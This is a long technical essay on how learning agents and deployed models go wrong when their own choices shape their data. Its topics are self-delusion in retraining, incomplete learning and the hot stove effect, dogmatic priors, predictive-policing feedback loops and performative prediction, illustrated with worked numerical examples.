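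Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining a model on its own actions fixes both failures. In the card game, the agent plays, keeps the games it wins, learns from those and plays again. Its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, because diamonds now always win and hearts still win half the time. The proof covers games that have finitely many states, actions and steps and end in a win or loss. It also requires the original model to give every action a nonzero probability in every state. Self-delusion is simpler to remove. When the model with the boxes opens them at random, it finds a prize half the time, so a model retrained on those results will predict a 50% chance of a prize.

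This seems to conflict with a warning from Ortega and colleagues, who say that a language model retrained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The cases differ in whether the results come from the world. An agent that opens a real box can find a frog, but a model that writes both the choice and the result can write in a prize every time. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) makes a related point about generated text, which never has to fit a continuation that someone else wrote. When the researchers stopped a model after 32 tokens and resumed the original human text, the fluent generated passage hurt prediction of the next human token more than random tokens did. So a builder who retrains an agent on its own output should make sure the results in the data come from the environment.

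Douglas and colleagues tested both repairs on small models. The test for self-delusion used a padlock with 15 switches, ten of which had the same correct setting in every game. The other five changed from game to game, and only the expert players knew them. A model that learned from these players expected the lock to open at once when it tried those five. Retraining on its own attempts mainly made its expectations more accurate. The measured gap between its predictions and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that learned only from random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

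To test the other failure, they had the model play noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. After two rounds of retraining, the model's average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round but rose again after the second. That rise is consistent with the proof, which establishes coherence only in the limit, but it leaves the reason for the better scores uncertain. They left full-scale language models to future work.

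### Evidence from current language models

There is still little direct evidence. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 do not compare a language model's beliefs with the two posteriors above, and most used models well behind the current best.

The most relevant study is *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). It asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and then give a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others a placeholder hid it. Seeing the answer gives the model no new information about the city. Without outside advice, the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B had an average error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was hidden, but was too high by 0.21 when it was visible. Across all trials, including those with advice,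 Gemma changed its mind 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more often to answers they could see.

This effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. That complicates the apparent explanation, self-delusion, because a system that simply confused its own output with outside evidence should treat both alike. A correct reasoner would give some weight to another model's answer and none to its own. Gemma did the reverse, which fits the researchers' interpretation that it was trying to stay consistent with itself.

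Whatever the cause, their method gives builders a simple test. The builder asks the agent for its probability of some hidden fact just before it acts, and again after it has committed to the action but before any result arrives. If the action can't change that fact, the two probabilities should match, and a rise means the agent is treating its own choice as evidence.

Getting a judgement from outside the affected context can limit the damage. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before it sees anything that might bias it. The paper's own method instead has the same agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. Neither method requires retraining. The paper's own method mainly protects against giving in to the user, and the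 agent can still see what it wrote earlier.

Bandit experiments offer less direct evidence. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it also explored little and preferred the best action it had tried. One would expect the small model's behavior from conditioning on actions, since a history full of one action suggests that whoever chose it had a reason. But a random policy generated those histories, so the experiment does not show how the model treats its own choices.

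Schmied and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and actions, with rewards from the bandit. When the history contained few repetitions, this cut how often the model chose the most frequent action from 70% to 35%. When the history contained many, the bias remained high. The partial improvement agrees with what Douglas and colleagues predict for retraining with real feedback, although other effects of the training could also explain it. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on bandit problems can perform about as well as Thompson sampling, but this result concerns rewards and does not show whether the models stopped treating their actions as evidence. Language models also tend to err more often after their own recorded errors. This related tendency, called self-conditioning, has better evidence and separate remedies.

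Animals face the same problem, and Ortega and colleagues point to the brain's solution as a parallel. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. The sensory system can then distinguish sensations the body caused from those that came from outside. Researchers think this may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

A language model may have a weak version of such a signal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model typically said the word was an accident. But if they also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. It apparently used its earlier internal state, and not just the text, to judge whether it had meant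 to write the word. Of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly. The researchers call such abilities highly unreliable, so a builder should still keep a separate record of which entries in a history came from the agent.

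## Finding beliefs that an agent's own choices shield from contrary data

An agent can distinguish its actions from its observations, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still stay wrong forever because it has stopped taking the action that would correct its belief. Economists call this incomplete learning. It is hard to notice because the forecasts the agent still gets to check may all be correct.

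Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. The risky option succeeds with probability 0.6, so it is the better choice, but the agent does not know this. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its posterior mean is (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2). The agent picks the option with the higher mean and takes the risky one in a tie.

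The mean drops below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. From then on the agent takes the safe option, which reveals nothing about the risky one, and the estimate never moves again. Probabilists know this as the gambler's ruin problem. Let x be the probability that the count of successes minus failures ever falls one step below its starting point. It falls at once with probability 0.4. Otherwise it first rises a step, and then has to fall two steps, one after the other, which has probability x²:

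x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3. Successes tend to outnumber failures over time, so ruin is not certain, and the answer is 2/3.

Two-thirds of agents therefore abandon the better option for good. They give up after five tries on average, and 60% of them give up after a single failure. After that one failure, an agent still assigns a 25% chance to the risky option being better.

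### Why the errors mostly run one way

If the risky option had succeeded only 40% of the time, the same agent would certainly have dropped it, again after five tries on average. An agent keeps choosing an option it overrates until the results lower its estimate, but it avoids an option it underrates, so no new results correct that estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

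Denrell and March show that the bias works especially against risky options and new ones. Results from a risky option vary more, so a bad start is more likely, and a new option has no earlier record to outweigh a bad start. They offer this as another explanation for behaviour that observers usually attribute to a timid character or culture.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who don't drop an option but choose it less often once they think it inferior. Suppose many managers try a supplier that delivers on time 50% of the time. After ten deliveries, half of the managers have seen six arrive on time and the other half have seen four. The satisfied managers each place 90 more orders and the disappointed ones each place ten. If half of those deliveries arrive on time, the satisfied managers finish with an average of 51% and the disappointed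 ones with 45%. The average estimate across all managers is then 48%, below the true rate of 50%, even though nobody stopped ordering.

According to Denrell and March, the bias shrinks when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory. But such a learner also persists longer with options that really are poor. A language-model agent that writes itself a lesson such as "this tool does not work" after one chance failure can instead give up too early on a tool that works.

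### Why looking ahead does not always help

The agent in the example values each choice only for its immediate payoff, but an agent that also values what it could learn can also fail to find the truth. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild examined a seller who picks from a finite list of prices and plans ahead optimally, and found that even this seller may never learn what demand is like. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems. They showed that an agent's beliefs settle under general conditions, but not always on the truth, and that in some cases the optimal strategy leaves learning incomplete.

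*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a pricing problem in which an agent can keep adjusting its actions and still stop learning. A seller meets one customer at a time and knows that one of two demand curves is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the flat one. The best price is 0.78 under the steep curve and 1.33 under the flat one. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is one half under both curves, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief.

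The seller always charges the price with the highest expected profit on the next customer. When the seller gives the flat curve a probability of 2/3, that price is 1 and never changes. Starting from another belief does not prevent this problem. As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the responses become less informative, and Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief cannot cross 2/3.

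A seller who starts at ½ can therefore end only at 0, certain that the curve is steep, or at 2/3. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present one, which gives the odds:

½ = P(stuck) × 2/3 + P(not stuck) × 0, so P(stuck) = 3/4

The seller always gets stuck if the flat curve is true, and gets stuck half the time if the steep one is. On every later customer, a stuck seller earns 6% less than the attainable profit if the curve is flat and 8% less if it is steep.

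Whether such a trap exists depends on the curves. For another pair in the same paper, the uninformative price is 0.95, but the seller's best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54, so this seller never charges 0.95 and learns the truth quickly.

### Resting points where nothing looks wrong

In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named the general idea self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player in a game does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. For instance, a shopkeeper may never raise prices because they fear a rival would undercut them, when the rival would in fact have raised prices too. The more familiar Nash equilibrium rules this out because it requires each player to do what is best given what the others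 would really do.

A single agent with no opponent can reach a similar resting point. Suppose a firm's average sales are 1 + x, where x is the size of its advertising campaign, and the campaign costs x²/2. The best choice is x = 1, for a profit of 1.5. But suppose the firm believes that average sales are 1.25 + 0.5x. It runs a campaign of 0.5 and gets sales of 1.5, just as it expected. It earns 1.375 and sees no reason to change.

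In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) ask whether an agent that starts with an open mind will end up at such a point. Their agent chooses x and observes y = α + βx + ε, where α and β are unknown and the noise ε is normally distributed. It knows the relation has this form and updates correctly. It needs variation in x to separate α from β. An action adds information about β roughly in proportion to the square of its distance from the average of past actions, so repeating the average action adds none.

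That distance tends to shrink. When the agent acts close to its average, the data barely change its estimate of β, so its next action barely changes either. Kaji and colleagues show that each step multiplies the distance by a random factor that averages about one. A long product of such factors usually approaches zero. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one of each multiplies the distance by 0.75. The distance shrinks fast enough that the total information about β stays finite, however long the agent continues.

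The proof requires the agent's rule to be smooth, so that small changes in belief cause small changes in action. The rule must also change the action when the estimated slope changes, even if the predicted outcome stays the same. A rule of always aiming for a fixed outcome fails the second requirement, and an agent that follows it may well learn the truth.

An agent that values information might not follow a smooth rule. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) that its optimal policy still stays close enough to a smooth one for the argument to work. The result holds for every discount factor below one, meaning any agent that values later payoffs even slightly less than earlier ones. In their models of advertising, pricing and inflation control, the optimal policy leads to a wrong estimate of β with probability one, and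 the agent can work out before it starts that this will happen.

"Wrong" here means not exactly right, and the theorem does not establish how large the error will be. The paper's simulations suggest that it can be large when the agent starts out fairly confident. The true slope was 1, and 256 simulated firms ran for 1,000 periods from each of several starting beliefs. The median final estimate was 0.53 from one starting belief and 1.36 from another. The results also depend on the world staying the same and the agent getting no other data. A competitor's experiments, or a price rise that a supplier forces on the firm, could provide the missing variation.

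### Fears that an agent never tests

The agents so far had reasonable priors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much a bad prior can harm AIXI. This harm is possible even though AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, which might seem to let enough evidence correct any odd choice of weights.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior for an arbitrary computable policy. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After any deviation, this environment gives zero reward forever, a state they call hell. The remaining weight goes to an ordinary mixture of environments. While AIXI follows the policy, the two parts predict exactly the same observations, so no experience changes their relative weights.

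Suppose the part that predicts hell for disobeying and the ordinary part have weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so disobeying is worth at most ε ÷ (1 + ε), even if the ordinary part predicts the best possible outcome. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobeying leads to hell and values disobeying at no more than 0.0099, so it will obey any policy from which it expects more than 0.01. For example, AIXI could go on predicting a sequence of bits with one third of its answers right, although random guessing would get half right.

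*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to more classes of environments by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviation. Leike and Hutter note an important exception, which is roughly that a Bayesian agent's performance approaches the best possible if the agent can recover from any mistake and looks ever further ahead.

The theorem shows that even an extremely intelligent agent can fail to discover that its fears are false. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy perfectly, but those results give it no evidence about whether the fear is true. The dogmatic prior is an artificial construction, and nobody would choose one on purpose.

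### How to look for a shielded belief

The stuck seller, the advertising firm and the dogmatic AIXI all predict well, so forecast accuracy is a poor test for shielded beliefs. A better test is to check how many times the agent tried each option it has dropped or avoided, how long ago, and with what results. If it dropped an option after one or two failures, its belief that the option is bad is suspect.

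The next step is to write down a rival belief under which the neglected option would be better, and to work out what each belief predicts under the agent's current policy. If the predictions are the same, more data from that policy cannot separate the two beliefs, and one has to look for an action for which the predictions differ.

For the stuck seller, charging 0.5 is such an action. The steep curve predicts that 95% of customers will buy at that price, and the flat curve predicts 65%. Among 20 customers, the expected sales are 19 under the steep curve and 13 under the flat one, a difference that would usually show which curve is right. The test would cost as much as the profit on three to eight customers at the best price. A seller who then switched to the best price would recover that cost within about 125 customers.

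### A full case: predictive policing

Ensign and Friedler model the feedback between patrols and crime records with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two regions, A and B, and one officer. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the region of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each region's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

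If the two regions have the same crime rate, the correct split is 50:50, but the urn does not tend towards it. The long-run split is random, with a distribution that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one region ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. An officer who chose the region by tossing a coin would learn the true rates.

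If the crime rates differ at all, the urn model sends too many patrols to the area with the higher rate. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct share for B is 52%, but Ensign and Friedler prove that B's share tends to 100% in the limit. With rates so close, the drift is extremely slow. Starting from large and equal numbers of balls, B's count would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, chance early on and the historical record would matter more. Discarding old records speeds up the drift, because recent patrols then dominate the count.

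A more realistic test used historical records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. The two regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and their estimated rates of drug crime were 3.69 and 2.82 a day. In proportion to those rates, the first region should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, in which each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, that region's share of patrols rose towards 100%.

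If reports from residents count as much as the crimes that patrols discover, Ensign and Friedler's formula gives the busier region a share of about 60%, only three points too high. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate and that patrols don't affect how much residents report.

The correction is to discard each record with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. Suppose A has a crime rate of 10% and gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, while B has a rate of 11% and gets the other 100. The patrols record 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. Discarding each record from A with probability 0.9 and each record from B with probability 0.1 leaves 9 and 9.9 on average, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11.

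With this correction, the simulated urns appeared to converge on the right split. Ensign and Friedler also applied it to the prediction model of PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering the incidents that went into the model without changing the model itself. The filtered results were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split, whereas the unfiltered results varied wildly from one simulated year to the next.

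All of this assumes that patrols discover crime at the true local rate. If officers record more offences in one neighbourhood for the same behaviour, the filter preserves that bias. Ensign and Friedler warn that their solution may then fail, and that a better model of how crimes enter the records would be needed.

### What the remedies cost

Dropping records wastes data, leaving about 19 of 101 in the example above. An agent can instead keep every record and weight it by 1 divided by the probability of sampling its region, a method that the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys. A's 90 records then count as 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and B's 11 as 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110. The ratio is again right on average, but each record from B now counts ten times, so the figure for B has a standard error of about 31, against 10 for A. The method can't help if the agent never samples B, because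 it has no records from B to reweight. It also requires the sampling probabilities, so the agent should record them when it makes each choice.

Forced deviations produce data that reweighting cannot. For the agent with the safe and risky options, the simplest version is to require a fixed number of risky trials before it may give up on the risky option. The table shows the effect when the risky option succeeds 60% of the time and when it succeeds 40% of the time. Losses are in the same units as the payoffs.

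| Required risky trials | Chance of abandoning the 60% option for good | Expected loss over 1,000 choices, 60% option | Expected loss over 1,000 choices, 40% option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 41% | 40 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5% | 3 | 10 |

A well-chosen test price, used only when the seller's belief calls for it, loses less profit than a blanket rule. Harrison and colleagues tried both repairs on their pricing problem and measured the loss as a multiple of the ideal profit from one customer. The blanket rule forbids prices close to 1. Keeping the price at least 0.20 away from 1 limited the loss to about 7 customers' worth over 10,000 customers, while a gap of 0.05 led to a loss of about 40. The other repair charges a test price only when the seller's belief comes near 2/3. With a test price of 0.5 and a wide enough range of beliefs triggering it, the loss over 2,000 customers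 was 4.1. With a test price of 1, the only price that reveals nothing, the loss was 144.

Randomising the choice is another way to force deviations. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulates an online florist that bids for search advertisements and learns how customers respond to them only when it bids. Advertising works well, but the florist initially gives this a probability of only 2%. A planner that acts on its best estimate never bids and loses more than half of the attainable revenue every season. Thompson sampling, which acts on a belief drawn at random, first bids after an average of 50 seasons if it draws once a season, and after three seasons if it draws in every period. In a strong market, the planner's ordinary choices already produce informative data, and it loses less than Thompson sampling over 500 seasons ($11 against $25).

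These costs are small because a bad price or an unprofitable bid does no lasting harm. According to Leike and Hutter, an exploring version of AIXI can escape its prior only by trying actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also enter a trap, a part of the world with low rewards and no way out. Where mistakes are permanent, evidence has to come from simulation, other people's records or a smaller version of the action.

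Selection decisions about people have a related problem, called selective labels. As Ensign and Friedler note, an employer learns only how the people it hired perform, and a parole board learns only whether the people it released offend again, so the labels for everyone else are missing. A randomised audit recovers some of these labels by accepting a small random sample of the cases the system would reject.

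Suppose a lender's model rejects 4,000 applicants because it predicts that 30% of them would default. A default costs the lender $1,000 and a repaid loan earns $250, so lending is profitable if fewer than 20% default. To audit the model, the lender approves 80 of the 4,000 at random. If the prediction is right, about 24 of the 80 will default and the audit will cost about $10,000. If only 12 default, the prediction is almost certainly too high, because a 30% default rate would produce 12 or fewer defaults in less than one in a hundred such audits. At the 15% rate found in the audit, lending to all 4,000 would earn about $250,000.

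The sample has to be random. If loan officers pick the most promising rejects, the result describes only applicants they find promising. Releasing prisoners at random could endanger others, so for parole an analyst can compare boards that differ in leniency, provided that cases reach them more or less by chance. This works because a lenient board releases some people whom a strict one would have held.

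### When stopping early is right

An agent can be right to stop experimenting before it knows the truth. Kaji and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any policy with a positive chance of learning the truth completely is suboptimal for every discount factor below one. Close to the best action, another experiment sacrifices little payoff, but the information gained is worth even less. Complete learning is compatible with the best possible payoff only for an infinitely patient agent, because the payoff lost to experiments then vanishes from the long-run average.

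For most agents, whether to require a minimum number of trials before giving up on a risky option depends on how many choices remain. Suppose the option's success rate is either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. Requiring 100 trials is then worthwhile only if the agent will choose more than about 150 times. With fewer choices ahead, the agent does better to give up as soon as failures outnumber successes, even though it will often be wrong. Agents that share their results can count their remaining choices together, so a chain of 30 shops can justify a test that a single shop could not.

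Stopping is also right when no likely result would change the action, or when a trial could do permanent harm. The general measure for such decisions is the value of information.

This reasoning applies only to the agent's own decisions. The advertising firm that believes the slope is 0.5 gives up 8% of its profit, which it might reasonably accept to avoid further tests. But someone who uses its estimate to plan a campaign four times as large will expect sales of 2.25 and get 3. An agent that stops early should therefore record its estimate together with the range of actions it tried and how often it tried them.

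## Retraining a model whose predictions change the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. This differs from the case of the seller stuck at a price of 1, who learned too little about its customers but didn't change the demand curve. When a navigation app sends thousands of people leaving a concert down a back road because it predicts that route will be the quickest, the road fills up and is no longer the quickest. A lender that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate makes them more likely to default, as it predicted. In both cases, the data collected afterward include the effects of the forecast.

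In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave this problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their main tool is the distribution map D, which takes a model's parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once people use that model. D(θ) describes the result of an intervention, because someone chooses the model and the world responds to it. The map stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

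A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model's error on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ affect both the model's loss on given data and the data itself. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that this model produced. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

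Neither property implies the other. A model can have the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, even though another model would have a lower loss if it were deployed instead. An optimal model may have a low loss partly because deploying it makes the outcome easier to predict, so another model can still fit the resulting data better.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is +1 or −1, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The model has one parameter, t, and forecasts a probability of 1/2 + t·x that y will be 1. The true probability is 1/2 + (m + e·t)·x, where m is the feature's effect and e is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

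If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is noise that no forecast can remove, and the second is the forecast's own error. A stable model has no error of its own, so t = m + e·t, which gives t = m/(1 − e). For the optimum, substituting the coin's probabilities gives:

PR(t) = 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t²

This is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e). With m = 0.1 and e = 0.25, the three natural candidates compare as follows:

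| Model | t | Forecast when x = +1 | True probability | Noise | Forecast error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any forecast was in use | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the probability by five percentage points. It still has the lowest risk, because its more extreme forecast pushes the true probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

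An analyst who saw only the data recorded under the optimal model would probably want to correct the model. Refitting gives t = 0.15 and lowers the loss on that data from 0.2300 to 0.2275. But once the refitted model is in use, the outcome moves back towards 50:50 and the risk rises to 0.2313. If e is negative, forecasts tend to defeat themselves, and the optimal model is more cautious than the stable one. With e = −0.25, t is 0.08 for the stable model and 0.067 for the optimal model.

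### Retraining until the model stops changing

The usual response to shifting data is to deploy a model, collect new data, refit the model to them, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. In the coin example, each refit sets t to 0.1 plus 0.25 times the old t. If t starts at 0, the next values are 0.1, 0.125, 0.1313 and 0.1328, and the distance to the stable value of 0.1333 shrinks to a quarter each time.

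Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement. If you picture each distribution as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

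The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. When γ is high, a small change in the slope of the loss hardly moves its lowest point. The smoothness, β, limits how fast that slope can change as the data or the parameters change.

If two deployed models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. That changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd, which moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies differences between models by at most εβ/γ, and the differences shrink toward zero if this factor is below one. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so the factor is 0.25 and five rounds remove more than 99.9% of the initial distance. With a factor of 0.9, that would take 66 rounds.

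When the condition fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose a model forecasts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so the refitted model forecasts 0, which produces an outcome of 1. The forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0, each with the largest possible loss. No stable model exists here, although always forecasting 1/2 would cut the loss to a quarter of that.

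Such jumps occur in practice whenever someone acts on a cutoff. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so a tiny difference in the prediction can noticeably change a student's prospects.

Weak feedback does not guarantee convergence if the loss lacks curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining alternates between the two ends of the allowed range, no matter how small the sensitivity is. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters supplies curvature but slightly changes the objective, so the result is only approximately the best model for the original loss.

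Nobody running a real system knows ε in advance, but the sizes of successive updates give some indication of it. In the coin example, the updates are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.00625, each a quarter of the one before. Updates that stay the same size or keep reversing direction suggest that retraining will not settle. Once the updates are as small as the sampling error, their ratio no longer means much.

Retraining too soon can miss much of the population's response to the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a new credit model works. One simple model of delay assumes that a fixed fraction of the population stays unchanged each period. If that fraction is 80% a month, data from the first month reflect only a fifth of the eventual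 response, and the coin's e would appear to be 0.05 instead of 0.25.

### Keeping the old data

In the example where the forecast alternated between 1 and 0, refitting to all the data so far, instead of only the latest, stops the swings. Each new forecast is then the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 1, the forecasts are 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2, the optimum.

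Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general result that covers this situation and holds for any learning algorithm with low regret, measured against the best fixed model in hindsight. With suitable losses, gradient descent and retraining on accumulated data both qualify. Suppose the algorithm deploys T models in turn, and someone then picks one of them at random for each new case. This mixture is stable to within the total regret divided by T, for any distribution map.

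Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that arrived. Because those data came from the deployed models, low regret is almost the definition of stability for the mixture. The rest of the proof shows that sampling noise averages out.

Earlier guarantees required the outcome to respond weakly and smoothly to the model's predictions. Otherwise, a single stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo show that even when one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. Choosing randomly from a mixture of models avoids both problems. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the mixture's distance from stability after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

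The mixture includes the early, poor models, and two identical loan applicants could get different forecasts because of a random draw. The result guarantees only that the mixture is stable. The mixture approaches the optimum in the alternating example, but it need not do so in general. If the world is also changing for outside reasons, old data may describe conditions that no longer hold.

The choice between replacing data and accumulating them also matters for generative models, which produce text or images. Suppose a model learns the frequencies of phrases from 1,000 samples and writes 1,000 new ones, and its successor learns only from those. A phrase that makes up one sample in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the new batch, after which it never returns. This loss of variety over repeated rounds is called model collapse. If variety is measured as the chance that two random samples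 differ, it falls on average to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 generations of replacement. If every new batch is instead added to the existing data, the expected fall stays below 0.1% however long the process runs, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. Accumulation also slows the buildup of systematic errors but does not stop it. If each model writes a certain phrase 1% less often than it appears in the training data, 1,000 generations leave about 94% of the phrase's original frequency with accumulated data and almost nothing with replaced data.

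### Error bars for a retrained model

Ordinary standard errors assume that the data came from a fixed source, but in repeated retraining, sampling error in one round changes the deployed model and therefore the next round's data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a central limit theorem for the retrained parameters. With large samples, the total error is approximately normal, and its variance is the sum of what remains from every earlier round.

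In the coin example, a quarter of each round's error carries over to the next, so the full standard error is only 3% larger than the usual one, which ignores earlier rounds. If nine tenths carried over, the full standard error would be 2.3 times the usual one after many rounds, and a nominal 95% interval based on the usual one would contain the stable value only about 61% of the time.

An interval for the stable model must also allow for how far the current model still is from it. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1 and the convergence factor is 0.25, the method adds about 0.008 to each side of the interval after four rounds of retraining.

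To calculate the carry-over, an analyst must know how the fit changes when the deployed model changes. Li and colleagues estimate this by deploying slightly altered versions alongside the main one, for example by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. They tested the method only in simulations of a regression problem with two parameters and a sensitivity of about 0.02. The intervals' coverage approached 90% as the samples grew. But ordinary intervals might have done nearly as well with such weak feedback, so the method remains untested on harder cases.

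### Whether to aim for the optimum

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. To test whether a model is stable, you refit it on the data it produces when deployed and see whether the parameters change. To show that it is optimal, you need to know how every other candidate would perform on the data that candidate would produce if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues show that even when retraining converges quickly, the performative risk can have a shape on which ordinary optimisation methods fail.

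They also prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the coin example, with t between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.067. So a stable model is a reasonable substitute for an optimal one if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that these assumptions can fail even for simple distribution maps, in which case retraining may settle on a clearly worse model.

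The alternative is to model the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method that deploys a range of models and records the resulting data, estimates the map from those data, and then searches the estimated map for the parameters with the lowest performative risk.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the coin responds linearly but not how strongly. With data from one model, the forecaster can estimate only the sum m + e·t, so at least two models are needed. Using t = 0 for 10,000 cases and t = 0.4 for another 10,000 gives standard errors of 0.017 for e and about 0.009 for the best t.

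Both trial models have a risk of 0.25, so over 20,000 cases the trial adds about 356 to the total loss compared with staying at the stable model. The optimum then reduces the loss by 0.0022 a case relative to the stable model, so it takes about 160,000 more cases to make up for the trial. Testing t = 0.1 and t = 0.2 instead would add a quarter as much loss in total for an equally precise estimate of e, but it would take 16 times as many cases.

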